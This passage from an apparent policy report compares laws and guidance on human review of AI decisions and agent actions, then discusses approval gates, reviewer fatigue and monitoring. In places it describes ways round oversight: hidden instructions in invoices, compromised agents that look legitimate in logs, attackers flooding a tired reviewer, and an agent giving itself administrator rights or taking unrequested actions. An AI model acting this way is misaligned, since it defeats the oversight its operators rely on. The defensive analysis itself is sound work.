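Article 14 requires human approval before action in only one case: remote biometric identification, in which software works out who someone is from a distance, for example by comparing a face with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The list of high-risk systems, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, excludes software whose only purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. The rule would therefore not cover a passport gate that compares a traveller with her own passport photograph.

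The two people can come from the same organisation, and one of them can be the system's operator, according to an explanatory recital to the Act reproduced by the German data protection consultancy DATUREX. The second person adds more if the two judgements are independent. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 40% of false matches. If they judge independently, both confirm a false match 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). If the second follows the first, the figure stays at 40%. The word "separately" suggests that the judgements should be independent, but the article does not require the employer to hide the first reviewer's answer from the second.

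The two-person requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A country could therefore exempt police forces, the most obvious users, from the strictest review rule in the Act, even though a false match can lead to an arrest.

Article 26 adds a requirement for police who search recordings after the event. To use such a system in a targeted search for a suspect or convicted person, they need authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. It must come from a court, or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and subject to judicial review. They do not need authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective, verifiable facts linked to the offence. A judge who grants authorisation approves the use of the system and has not checked whether any particular match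 is right.

The article also forbids police from basing a decision with an adverse legal effect solely on the system's output. An officer therefore needs evidence besides the match before, for example, seeking a charge, but the article does not specify how much.

### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has restricted automated decisions since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Such decisions can include refusing a loan or rejecting a job application. The article does not list high-risk areas.

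The article allows a fully automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their own point of view and contest the decision. Organisations can therefore either have a person take the decision, or automate it under one of these exceptions and provide human reconsideration.

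An employer could try to avoid the rule on decisions based "solely" on automated processing by having someone click "reject" beneath each recommendation. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. The guidelines are not law, but the authorities that adopted them also enforce the regulation.

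In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice rejected another argument for avoiding the rules on automated decisions. The case involved SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency to explain it. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but declined to reveal how it weighted her information. It argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision.

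The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. If SCHUFA's argument had succeeded, nobody could have been answerable under Article 22, because the bank could have said that its employee made the decision and SCHUFA could have said that the bank did.

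The court's reasoning applies easily to agents that work in chains. If employers nearly always follow the ranking that a recruitment company's agent produces, the recruitment company may be the one taking the automated decision, even though a person at each employer sends the rejection. It is enough that the recipient almost always relies on the output, but the court did not set a minimum level of reliance.

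### California's definition of a reviewer

California's privacy regulator has written rules for technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They cover significant decisions about employment, housing, education, financial services and healthcare. Businesses already using such technology must comply by 1 January 2027, according to The Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026).

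Under the rules, a reviewer counts as a human decision-maker only if they understand and evaluate the output, consider other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A manager who approves a list of recommended rejections would not qualify if she did not know what the scores behind them meant, or if only head office could overturn the rejections.

These rules let a business choose whether to employ such a reviewer. If it does, the technology no longer replaces human judgement, and the business avoids the duties that apply to automated decisions. If it doesn't, it must generally notify people before using the technology and let them opt out, though it can avoid some opt-outs by offering an appeal to a qualified human. This seems sensible, because businesses can compare the cost of real review with the cost of notices and opt-outs. But businesses also have an incentive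 to claim a qualifying reviewer they do not have, because a successful claim frees them from all of those duties.

### Dismissal and discipline under SB 947

On 30 September 2026 California's governor signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which applies from 1 July 2027. According to the Legal 500's *California Enacts SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss a worker, a ban no other state currently has. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a person corroborate the decision.

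If a warehouse's software flags a worker as unproductive, a manager who dismisses him on the flag alone breaks the law. If the flag is the main reason for the dismissal, someone must first check it against the data behind it or against other information, such as a supervisor's evaluation or an interview with a witness. The employer may not use the flag if that person finds that the worker was on approved leave, or if nobody can corroborate it. Defaulting to "no" when evidence is lacking is unusual, and the agents described earlier do the opposite by proceeding when nobody answers.

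The corroboration could still be weak because the reviewer may use the same data as the software. If those records came from a broken scanner, she could recheck them and confirm the mistake. A careful employer would look for evidence beyond what the software used.

The statute does not define "primarily", as business groups pointed out before it passed. It partly makes up for this by shifting the burden of proof. In a case under these provisions, once someone shows that the employer used such a system for the decision, the employer must prove that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it otherwise complied. Employers therefore have a reason to record who reviewed the output and what that person examined.

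The penalty is $500 per violation, and a large employer might rather pay $50,000 for 100 violations than pay for investigators. The state's Labor Commissioner can also order temporary relief that preserves the status quo, which may matter more than the penalty to a worker about to lose his income. The act does not cover gig workers or hiring, and a union contract can waive it by providing specified protections.

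The act requires human work before a dismissal. After a decision that relied primarily on software, workers receive a written notice and can request a description of their data that the software used. The Legal 500 lists no right to have the employer reconsider.

In mid-September 2026, several California bills on the clinical use of AI were awaiting the governor's decision, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). One, AB 1979, would stop healthcare providers from using AI to perform independently any clinical function that the law reserves for licensed professionals. Another, AB 2575, would protect health workers' freedom to override an AI system's advice and would stop developers and deployers from using a worker's choice as a defence in court. It addresses the danger that companies will use a human reviewer to absorb blame, which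 the other laws described here largely ignore.

### Colorado's right to reconsideration

Colorado's SB 26-189, signed in May 2026, replaced the state's earlier AI law before that law's main duties took effect. It applies from 1 January 2027 to technology that materially influences a consequential decision in areas such as employment. Developers must give deployers documentation that covers topics including appropriate human review. Deployers must explain the technology's role within 30 days of an adverse outcome. The affected person can then ask for meaningful human review and reconsideration, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A company that rejects 50,000 applicants a year will probably argue that it is not commercially reasonable to review each complaint.

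Colorado's attorney general cannot enforce the law for now. The federal government joined a lawsuit against the state's original act in April 2026, and on 27 April the court entered an order both sides had agreed to. According to The Legal 500, the attorney general cannot start an investigation or enforcement action over violations of either version of the law that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on a request to suspend it. The plaintiff must file that request within 28 days after Colorado adopts its final regulations, and the state was still holding hearings on them in late October.

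If Colorado adopted the regulations on 1 December 2026 and the court ruled on 1 March 2027, the protected period would run to 15 March. The attorney general could not take action against an employer for refusing a review in February, even after the period ended, because the order's protection depends on when the violation occurred. The statute would still have been in force in February, since the order limits enforcement without invalidating the law.

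Colorado's trigger, "materially influences", is probably the broadest of the American ones. Connecticut's new law applies where a tool is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision, and SB 947's corroboration duty applies where the employer "primarily" relies on it. If a manager reads an agent's score, looks at the personnel file for five minutes and follows the score, Colorado's law would very likely cover the decision, and SB 947 might. California's privacy rules would probably not apply if the manager understood the score and could have rejected it. Lawyers will argue over these differences because they depend on what the manager was thinking.

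### Guidance that creates no new duties

Regulators have also published advice on agents, which, unlike the statutes, is not binding. On 19 October 2026 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms, published examples of good practice in using AI. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) reports that the FCA's paper has 20 short case studies and covers AI that firms build, buy or use inside other software. The FCA describes the examples as illustrative and creates no new requirements. Good practice includes clearly defined triggers for referring a case to a person and, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, meaningful oversight rather than box-ticking.

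The FCA also warns firms against relying too heavily on a human to prevent poor outcomes. According to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), if a person often has to intervene, the firm should consider changing the model or how it uses the model. This advice fits the evidence on reviewers better than a requirement for human approval alone does.

The paper has some force because binding rules back it. Financial firms must already avoid causing consumers foreseeable harm, and their senior managers are personally accountable for the areas they run. The FCA could act against a firm for breaching these rules, and the paper's examples indicate how it is likely to interpret them.

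Later FCA guidance deals with agents directly. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that firms should consider whether to accept payments instructed by an AI agent, and what liabilities they would take on. They should also work out how to tell that they are dealing with an agent, and what it may do. None of these expectations requires a person to approve each payment. The FCA intends to develop standards for agents in finance that cover delegated authority and accountability, and these could eventually come closer to requiring such approval.

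This gap may not yet affect most British firms. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports a Bank of England and FCA survey in which 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that humans make and carry out. The respondents do not represent the whole sector. Mondaq's *The Mills Review* summarises an FCA-commissioned review, which forecasts that some uses will move further along a five-level scale. At level four, the AI acts but a human signs off key steps, and at level five the human observes while the AI executes.

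Cybersecurity agencies focus on agents' actions rather than their decisions. In 2026 the US agency CISA, with the National Security Agency and allied partners, issued guidance on agents in organisations' computer systems. According to Enterprise Security Tech's *CISA and Global Cyber Agencies Push Identity-First Security Model for Agentic AI*, the guidance recommends a human in the loop for high-risk actions and suggests that organisations begin with low-risk tasks. In one scenario, a compromised agent with excessive permissions approves payments or alters contracts while appearing legitimate in the logs. This resembles the forged invoice case, which most of the binding laws don't address.

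Singapore's government published a framework for agentic AI in January 2026. Like the CISA guidance, it is voluntary and applies to actions of any kind. It recommends that organisations limit in advance what an agent can do, define checkpoints at which a person must approve, such as before an irreversible action, and check whether the approvers' oversight works.

### Four agents compared

The table shows how the general rules apply to four agents that act without supervision. Each rule applies only in its own jurisdiction, and "now" means the rule is already in force.

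| Agent | Design for oversight | Competent overseer | Person takes or confirms the decision | Human reconsideration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays invoices | None | None | None | None |
| Rejects job applicants | EU AI Act, December 2027 | EU AI Act, December 2027 | GDPR, now, unless an exception applies; California, January 2027, as a way to avoid other duties | GDPR, now, if the employer relies on contract or consent; Colorado, January 2027, where commercially reasonable |
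| Dismisses a worker | EU AI Act, December 2027 | EU AI Act, December 2027 | GDPR, now, unless an exception applies; SB 947, July 2027 | GDPR, now, as for applicants; probably Colorado, January 2027 |
| Matches faces for police | EU AI Act, December 2027 | EU AI Act, December 2027 | EU AI Act, December 2027: two people, unless the law exempts police; no adverse legal decision on a match alone | EU police data directive, now, where a law permits automated decisions |

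The police entry in the last column comes from a separate directive, because the GDPR does not cover criminal investigations. The directive forbids fully automated decisions that harm people unless a law permits them and provides at least a right to human intervention. The AI Act's deadline can be as late as August 2030 for police systems in use before December 2027.

The row for invoices is empty because paying a supplier is not a decision about a person in any of the listed areas. In a marginal case, a self-employed plumber might argue that the GDPR entitled her to a human decision if the agent refused to pay her genuine invoice and the money mattered enough to her. But no general rule requires a person to check a payment before the agent makes it, even if the agent is about to send €48,000 to a criminal.

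No general human-review rule described here requires a person to approve an agent deleting a company's files, publishing code, changing a supplier's bank details, emailing every customer or posting wrong advice on an internal forum. SB 947's definition expressly excludes firewalls, spam filters and identity and access management tools, so the bill generally doesn't cover software that changes who can open which systems. The Omnibus clarifies that AI intended only for efficiency or automation does not fulfil a "safety function", which is one of the ways a component of a machine can become high-risk.

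Other laws apply to the consequences of an agent's actions. An organisation whose agent exposes personal data may have broken its duty to keep the data secure, and a company whose agent pays a criminal instead of a supplier still owes the supplier. These laws give organisations a reason to supervise their agents but let them decide how.

### The dispute over scope

Defenders of the present approach make a good argument that the law should require review when the deployer's mistakes would fall on someone else. A rejected job applicant did not choose the software, usually cannot see how it works, and has little power to challenge the employer. A firm that pays a forged invoice, by contrast, chose its own agent and loses its own money, so it already has a motive to be careful.

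Defenders of narrower rules can also point to the drawbacks of wider ones. Only about 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's data appeared irreversible, so a law that required approval for every action would interrupt more than a hundred recoverable actions for each irreversible one. The resulting fatigue would make reviewers more likely to miss the irreversible action. Such a law would also cover nightly backups and calendar reminders, which have run unattended for decades without much harm.

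The argument's weakness is its assumption that harm to outsiders comes from decisions about them. When Meta staff gained access to user data in March 2026, no one had made a decision about the users, so a rule about hiring or credit would not have helped them. Nor would such a rule help patients whose appointments disappear because an agent erased a clinic's database. These people are as powerless as the applicant. Harms of this kind are likely to become more common as agents gain more tools, but the rules still cover only scores and recommendations.

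Legislators could tie an oversight duty to specific actions without regulating all automation. European rules on algorithmic trading already do this by requiring investment firms to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once in an emergency, whether or not any order concerns an individual. Maintaining this ability takes far less work than approving each trade, and it suits actions that happen too fast for a person to judge.

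A general statute would be harder to draft. The CISA guidance can recommend a human in the loop for "high-risk actions" and leave each organisation to decide which those are, but a company that could be fined would need to know in advance which actions count. A short list of actions would be clear but would soon be out of date. A test based on consequences would last longer, but an agent's deployer would have to predict them. Deleting a file, for example, may be trivial or disastrous depending on whether a backup exists.

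The case for extending the law is strongest where an action can seriously and irreversibly harm outsiders, because the deployer's own losses are then a poor measure of the damage. The case is weak where an agent pays a forged invoice and the firm that deployed it bears the loss. That firm still has good reason to have a person check some payments, though no statute will specify which ones.

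## Which actions should wait for a person's approval

No statute specifies which of the hypothetical firm's payments a person should check, so the firm has to decide. A rule could instead require anyone who deploys an agent to have a person review certain actions.

### The argument for compulsory review

The case for such a rule has four premises:

1. Some actions by agents do serious or irreversible harm.
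2. Testing and fixed rules cannot exclude all of these actions in advance.
3. A person who reviews actions before they take effect can catch a useful share of the harmful ones.
4. Firms left alone will review too little.

An agent can do serious harm even when it is working normally and hasn't been hacked. In a March filing to NIST, Anthropic (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to delete last month's emails and emails from a particular person. The user means only the emails that fit both descriptions, but the agent deletes everything that fits either. Irreversible actions made up only 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's usage data, but that is still about 8,000 calls. Many of them were probably harmless, since sending a routine email is as irreversible as leaking a password. The rarity of serious harm is therefore a reason to keep compulsory review narrow, but a weak argument against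 requiring it at all.

A firm can make some harms impossible without involving a reviewer, which counts against the second premise. Anthropic points out that an agent that makes payments may not need the ability to pay every possible recipient. If the hypothetical firm's agent could pay only the accounts already on file, the forged invoice would fail whatever the model did. Many companies favour such controls. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) summarises more than 80 filings to NIST, several of which call for at least one fixed control outside the model. However, suppliers do change banks, and somebody has to decide whether to accept a new account number. An agent that handles varied requests also needs broad permissions, and whether an unexpected method is clever or unwelcome often depends on facts that the agent doesn't have and the rule doesn't include. Fixed rules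 reduce the number of decisions that need a person, but some will remain.

The objection to the third premise is that people can no longer follow what the most capable agents do. An opinion article on Mondaq sorts agents by complexity (how hard it is for a person to understand their operations in time) and consequence (what they are able to do). The article argues that human review is impossible where both are high, because the agents are too fast and opaque and interact with too many unknown systems. This is convincing for a network of agents trading with one another, but much less so for a single payment, which a clerk can check against a supplier's record. If nobody can judge a dangerous action, that is also a reason not to let an agent take it. The article advises most companies to start with simpler agents.

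Anthropic's filing contains evidence for and against the fourth premise. Anthropic describes market incentives as "broadly aligned" with better security, because large customers want guarantees before they give agents sensitive work. It also concedes that incentives for tools that connect agents to other services currently reward "shipping fast and connecting broadly". TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, an opinion piece by an executive at a networking company, cites research in which 57% of IT leaders expected to remove humans from the loop within a year. The article does not name the research, and removing a reviewer who catches nothing may be sensible, so the figure does not show that firms review too little.

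Trade associations told NIST that they want guidance to stay voluntary. Wallsten and Oh Lam doubt that it would in practice, because courts could use a published standard to judge whether a firm was negligent, and insurers and government buyers could demand compliance. Such pressure would weaken the case for a statute, but it would take years to develop, and a lawsuit compensates people only after the harm. Customers' demands for security do even less for outsiders, who aren't customers, so the fourth premise is most plausible where the harm falls on outsiders.

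Even if all four premises are true, they do not show that review works better than other precautions. They also do not establish how many actions a reviewer should see, and requiring review of too many could cause reviewers to catch fewer harmful ones.

### Six tests for selecting actions

An organisation can use six tests to decide which actions should wait.

| Test | Question | Example of an action that would wait |
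|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Can anyone restore the earlier state, and at what cost? | Erasing a database that has no backup |
| Value | How much money or property is at stake? | Renewing a $1 million contract |
| Number of people affected | How many people would a mistake reach? | Emailing every customer |
| Sensitivity of data | Would the action use or reveal confidential information? | Sending a personnel file outside the firm |
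| Novelty | How far does the action depart from the usual pattern? | Paying a bank account for the first time |
| Change to the agent's own permissions | Could the agent do more afterwards? | Giving itself an administrator's role |

Singapore's voluntary framework for agents uses a similar list. According to Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), its four triggers for human approval are high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits that users set.

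A change to the agent's own permissions needs a separate test because it can pass most of the other tests. It may cost nothing, affect nobody at the time and take an administrator a minute to reverse. But once the agent has an administrator's role, it may be able to change the other tests' thresholds.

The forged €48,000 invoice passed the firm's only test, which was a limit on value. A novelty test would have held it for approval, since the firm had never paid that account. Lowering the limit to €10,000 would have held it too, but it would also have held every genuine invoice above €10,000.

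**Many small payments.** Suppose the criminal instead sends 96 invoices for €500 each. None would exceed even a €5,000 threshold, and one mistaken payment of €500 would do the firm little harm. The firm therefore has to apply the value test to a running total for each account. The eleventh payment to an account would then bring its total to €5,500 and wait for approval. A running total across all the agent's payments would not work, because a firm that pays 400 genuine invoices a day would pass any sensible limit by mid-morning. If the criminal used 96 different accounts, each total would stay low, and the firm would have to notice a sudden increase in new accounts. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends considering such signals, including the frequency of requests, the time of day and recent anomalies.

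Actions that are routine on their own can be harmful in combination. For example, an agent might read a password, write a file in a public folder and then publish the folder, which together may expose the password. Software could mark a run as soon as the agent reads a secret, then hold anything that would leave the firm until a person approves it. Many harmless runs also use passwords, so reviewers would get more requests.

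**Confidential conclusions from permitted documents.** Anthropic's filing describes a hypothetical agent that has no access to the personnel system but works out employees' salaries from budgets, public information and offer letters in shared storage. The agent is allowed to read each of these sources, so a reviewer who approved the readings one at a time would see nothing wrong. No approval gate handles this case well, and the firm would do better to move the offer letters out of shared storage.

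Some commands that look dangerous are harmless. Developers, for example, routinely delete whole folders of downloaded code that they can download again. A reversibility test that flagged every command containing the word "delete" would fill the approval queue with these requests, and it would miss a deletion written in encoded form. The test has to consider what the action would change, which the command alone often doesn't show.

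AWS also recommends that fixed rules make the final risk classification, because a language model that reads the invoice could follow instructions hidden in it and label the payment low-risk. The rules can take a model's opinion as an optional input, but they should check it. A cautious firm could let the model send a payment to stricter review but never to looser review.

### Why reviewing more can catch less

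Every additional test sends more actions to the reviewer. The benefit depends on two quantities:

errors caught = errors sent to review × detection rate

The detection rate is the share of those errors that the reviewer notices, and it tends to fall as the queue grows and approval fatigue sets in. The rates in this example are invented. Of the hypothetical firm's 400 daily invoices, four are wrong or fraudulent. If the finance manager reviews all 400 and notices 30% of the errors, she catches an average of 1.2 a day (4 × 0.3). If software sends her only the 20 riskiest invoices, which contain three of the errors, and she notices 90% of those, she catches an average of 2.7 (3 × 0.9).

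A reviewer catches more than twice as many errors by reviewing a twentieth of the invoices as by reviewing all of them. A higher detection rate is plausible because she has more time for each invoice. If she has time to spend one minute on each of 400 invoices in a day, she can spend twenty minutes on each of 20, which is enough to telephone a supplier.

The result depends heavily on how well the software picks invoices that contain errors. Twenty invoices chosen at random would contain 0.2 errors on average, and the manager would catch 0.18. At 90% detection, the selected invoices must contain at least a third of the four errors (1.33) on average to match a full review. If they contain three, she needs to catch only 40% of them to match it.

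We can use the same calculation to set the length of the queue. If doubling it to 40 invoices raised the average number of errors in it from 3 to 3.5 but reduced detection from 90% to 75%, she would catch 2.6 errors (3.5 × 0.75), slightly fewer than before. The additional invoices would take some of her attention away from the riskiest ones.

Counting errors also treats them as equal. If the one error outside the queue is usually the largest, the firm could catch more mistakes and still lose more money, so it should rank invoices by likely loss as well as by likelihood of error. It should also check a few invoices outside the queue at random. Ten a day would include only about seven of the errors that the software had passed over a year of 250 working days, but that would give the firm a rough idea of how many it was missing. Random checks would also mean that criminals could not rely on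 staying below a known threshold.

### A model of reviewer capacity

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, applies a similar idea to coding agents. In the model, software gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold go ahead and the rest go to a reviewer, so lowering the threshold sends the reviewer more. The reviewer's reliability, *r*, depends on the number of reviews so far, *n*, and on a capacity, *C*:

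r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

The reviewer is 100% reliable for the first *C* reviews. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20%. With a capacity (*C*) of 25, reliability is 60% at the 45th review and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan ran this model on 125 actions that a coding agent might take, labelling 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. The set is deliberately difficult, with many ambiguous and disguised commands. Fixed rules scored the clear cases and Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, scored the others.

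| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions reviewed at the safest setting | Dangerous actions that get through at that setting | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

For all three capacities, reviewing about two-thirds of the actions is safer than reviewing all of them. But even the safest setting sends the reviewer 80 of the 125 actions (64%), far more than the reviewer has capacity for. The reviewer has to see that many because the scoring software was poor at separating safe actions from dangerous ones. Turan found that the software could catch every dangerous action only by also sending nearly every safe one to review. A firm with better scoring could keep its queue much shorter.

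In the model, an attacker could also exploit fatigue by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. Suppose the reviewer has a capacity of 25. If the software sends 88% of routine actions to review, 50 harmless actions are enough for the malicious one to get through 40% of the time. If it sends 26%, the attack fails until the attacker adds about 100 harmless actions. With 250, the malicious action gets through about equally often in both settings.

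These percentages come from a simulation with no human reviewers. Turan assumed that the reviewer tires and chose how quickly, so the finding that too much review reduces safety follows from that assumption. The formula also leaves out recovery during breaks and assumes the reviewer starts out perfectly reliable, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. Turan acknowledges that a larger share of dangerous actions would probably get through in practice, and claims only the general shape of the result. All the findings rest on the same 125 actions, labeled by one person.

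The labels are also open to dispute. Turan had a language model classify the actions in the role of three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. In the cautious role it called 45 actions safe, and in the pragmatic role 87. Agreement among the three roles was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Human reviewers might agree more or less, but a firm should expect its staff to disagree about which actions are risky, and should settle the thresholds before they start reviewing.

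Turan limits the approach to judgements that have no clear right answer. When the right answer is eventually known, as with bank fraud, a firm can check the predictions of people and software against actual outcomes and use whichever is more accurate. This applies to forged invoices, because the genuine supplier will eventually ask for its money. The hypothetical firm should therefore set its queue from its own record of past errors and ignore the 64%.

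### How platforms grade approval

AWS's Bedrock Agents service offers developers two kinds of approval gate. AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* explains them with an assistant that books employees' leave. The assistant can look up a leave balance without approval, but it needs approval to book, change or cancel leave, which alters a database.

With user confirmation, the agent pauses and the application shows the employee the proposed action and its details, such as three days off from a certain date. The employee can only confirm or reject it. With return of control, the agent prepares the request and hands it to the application, which lets the employee edit it before carrying it out. An employee who notices that the leave starts on a Sunday can correct the date without starting over.

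Editing a request can invalidate checks the agent has already made. The agent checks the leave balance before it hands over the request, so if the employee then changes three days to 100, the application has to check the balance again. Similarly, a finance manager who corrects an amount on an approval screen should not be able to exceed her payment limit.

AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function* recommends confirmation as protection against instructions hidden in material an agent reads. For a payment, the standard confirmation shows only the details of the proposed transaction, so the developer would have to add the account number on file to the screen for the user to spot a forged invoice.

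AWS's general guidance sorts actions into tiers. Agents can read data without approval, low-risk changes need one reviewer's approval, and financial transactions, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, which may involve several reviewers. If nobody answers in time, the request normally passes to someone else or the software blocks the action. This is safer than the HiveMQ default of approving an action after five minutes without a response.

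The guidance also allows standing approvals, in which a reviewer accepts a type of action once and later actions of that type go ahead. Under the guidance, each one should cover only a specific command or resource, be easy to revoke, and either exclude high-risk actions or require them to be reconfirmed periodically. Microsoft's *Enabling makers to require human approval for tool calls* (2026) describes a looser setting for Copilot Studio, which makes a chosen tool, such as one that processes payments, wait until a person approves it, denies it or approves it "for the session". The feature was still in development on 1 September, with release planned for that month. If session approval covers every later payment in the session, a manager who approves one genuine invoice could also be approving a forged one she has never seen.

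Microsoft gives automated reviewers a larger role. According to Bengio and colleagues, the company told NIST that human reviewers should see only higher-impact or uncertain actions, and cited AI approvals in Copilot Studio as an example. Microsoft's *FAQ for AI Approvals* explains that a model compares a request with the organisation's written criteria, then approves or rejects it with a reason. The organisation can add human approval stages for critical or ambiguous cases.

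Microsoft's account does not clearly separate routine decisions from critical ones. The FAQ lists invoices among the intended uses, with the model matching amounts to purchase orders and confirming that the required documents are present. It also warns that Microsoft did not design the system for high-stakes decisions affecting finances, such as loan approvals. A €48,000 invoice could belong in either group. The forged one would pass both checks, and because it looks ordinary, nothing obvious would lead the model to flag it as ambiguous. An organisation that uses AI approvals for invoices should therefore define the high-stakes cases in its rules, for instance by requiring a person to approve every new bank account.

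Other platforms add further grades. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, asks for confirmation before consequential actions, requires the user to watch it work on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. Refusal is useful because it leaves no request for a tired person to approve. Microsoft's *Introducing request for information in Copilot Studio agent flows* describes a pause that collects written input from named reviewers. The hypothetical firm could use this pause to have the manager type the supplier's account number from the firm's own records, which takes more attention than a click.

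Bengio and colleagues recommend relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This works for frequent errors, which show up quickly, but rare, serious errors take much longer to appear. An agent that makes one serious error in every 1,000 actions has an 82% chance of completing 200 actions without one. A firm would need to observe about 3,000 consecutive actions without a serious error to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 1,000, and that result would apply only to actions like the ones it had tested.

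### Approving a whole plan in advance

A person can also approve an agent's plan before the agent starts work. NIST calls such plans "flight plans" and suggests they could reduce the fatigue caused by repeated approval requests. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, the agent can read files and ask questions but cannot change anything until it has presented a plan. Anthropic argues in its filing that this directs the user's attention to the overall approach, where it is most useful.

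A developer who would struggle to assess the fortieth command in a session can easily see from a plan that the agent intends to rewrite the wrong part of a program. Anthropic acknowledges that the plan has to be short enough to read, but a short plan leaves out details. For example, "Pay all invoices that match a purchase order" is a clear and sensible plan, but approving it would also allow the agent to pay a forged invoice that matches one.

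The agent may also learn something halfway through that makes the approved plan unsuitable. If it then improvises, it takes actions the person did not approve. Instructions to the model cannot reliably prevent this. To enforce the plan, other software has to compare each tool call with it and stop the run when they differ. Plans precise enough for this comparison are longer and harder for people to read.

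Payments are unusually well suited to advance approval because the agent can list every supplier, account and amount before any money moves. The hypothetical firm could have the agent prepare one list a day, with new accounts and unusual amounts at the top, and pay only the items a person has approved. A coding agent's actions are harder to list in advance because each step often depends on the result of the last. Anthropic treats plan review as a supplement to approving individual actions, which seems right for this kind of work.

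### Alternatives to prior approval

**Monitoring** works well for harm that builds up gradually, such as the 96 small payments, because the pattern becomes visible before the loss is large. Responses can also be gradual. Bengio and colleagues describe an IBM framework that first slows the agent's tool calls, then isolates sensitive resources, and shuts the agent down only in critical cases.

Monitoring comes too late to stop a single irreversible action, and its usefulness depends on what the records contain. TechRadar's article describes a hypothetical agent that repairs a network fault at four in the morning and also makes three other, broader changes. Later that morning someone reads the logs, sees that the network works and moves on. Bengio and colleagues want monitoring to run independently of the agent so that the agent's own report is not the only evidence.

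**Delayed execution** holds an action for a fixed time, then carries it out unless someone objects. The hypothetical firm could hold overnight payments until noon. A delay helps only if somebody reviews the action in that time, and a manager can't review 400 held payments any more easily than 400 approval requests. It works better when the firm alerts the person most likely to notice a mistake. If the firm emailed the genuine supplier at the address on file to say that payment was about to go to a new account, the supplier would have a strong reason to reply at once. Some actions, such as blocking an attacker or selling shares in a falling market, lose their value if they are delayed.

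**Undo** lets the agent act at once and relies on someone reversing its mistakes. According to Bengio and colleagues, Google Cloud proposes "agent undo stacks", which group related actions so that an administrator can reverse them as a unit. This would make a faulty update to 300 customer records much easier to repair. But undo cannot make a disclosed secret private again, and restoring a supplier's record does not bring back money already paid to the wrong account. Someone also has to discover the mistake first, and the longer that takes, the more later work depends on the faulty records.

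**Spending limits** cap the loss without anyone having to recognise a fraud, but they apply equally to genuine and forged payments. If the firm's 400 daily invoices average €2,000, it pays €800,000 a day, and a daily limit of €50,000 would stop the agent after 25 invoices. A limit high enough for normal business would also let the forged invoice through. Limits are more useful when they apply only to riskier payments, for example a maximum of €1,000 to any account in its first month. They don't prevent harm that doesn't involve a payment, such as publishing a customer list.

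**Automated reviewers** do not get tired, and in Anthropic's experiment an automated check blocked far more of the planted commands than people did. But they can fail in the same way as the agent. If both approve any invoice that matches a purchase order, both will approve a forged invoice that matches. A second model helps most when it has different information, such as the supplier's payment history. Microsoft's FAQ warns that documents can contain hidden instructions that override the reviewer's own, and that a model may miss what a person would notice, such as an expense that looks too high for a particular trip. When Turan replaced Haiku with Sonnet, a larger and more capable Anthropic model, scores on the same difficult actions improved only modestly.

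In the hypothetical firm, the finance manager's time is probably best spent reviewing the first payment to any new account. A fixed rule can identify these payments without a language model, and there should be few enough that she can telephone each supplier, using the number in the firm's records rather than the one on the invoice. Automated checks and running totals can cover payments to familiar accounts, where the usual mistake is a duplicate or a wrong amount and the supplier has a reason to return the money because it wants to keep the firm's business.

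## Checking which agent is acting and on whose authority

A rule that holds an agent's payment to a new account works only if the payment system can detect that the request comes from an agent. At the hypothetical firm it can't, because the agent signs in as the finance manager. The firm lacks machine-side verification, in which the receiving system (here, the payment system) checks each request before it takes effect. The system checks which agent is making the request, who its principal is, and whether the request falls within the authority the principal delegated. Software does this in a fraction of a second, so the firm could check all 400 invoices without tiring anyone.

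### Impersonation and delegation

An agent that uses a person's login impersonates that person, and the receiving system can identify only the person. Under delegation, the system can identify both the agent and the person it acts for. RFC 8693, the Internet Engineering Task Force's (IETF) 2020 standard for exchanging one token for another, draws this distinction.

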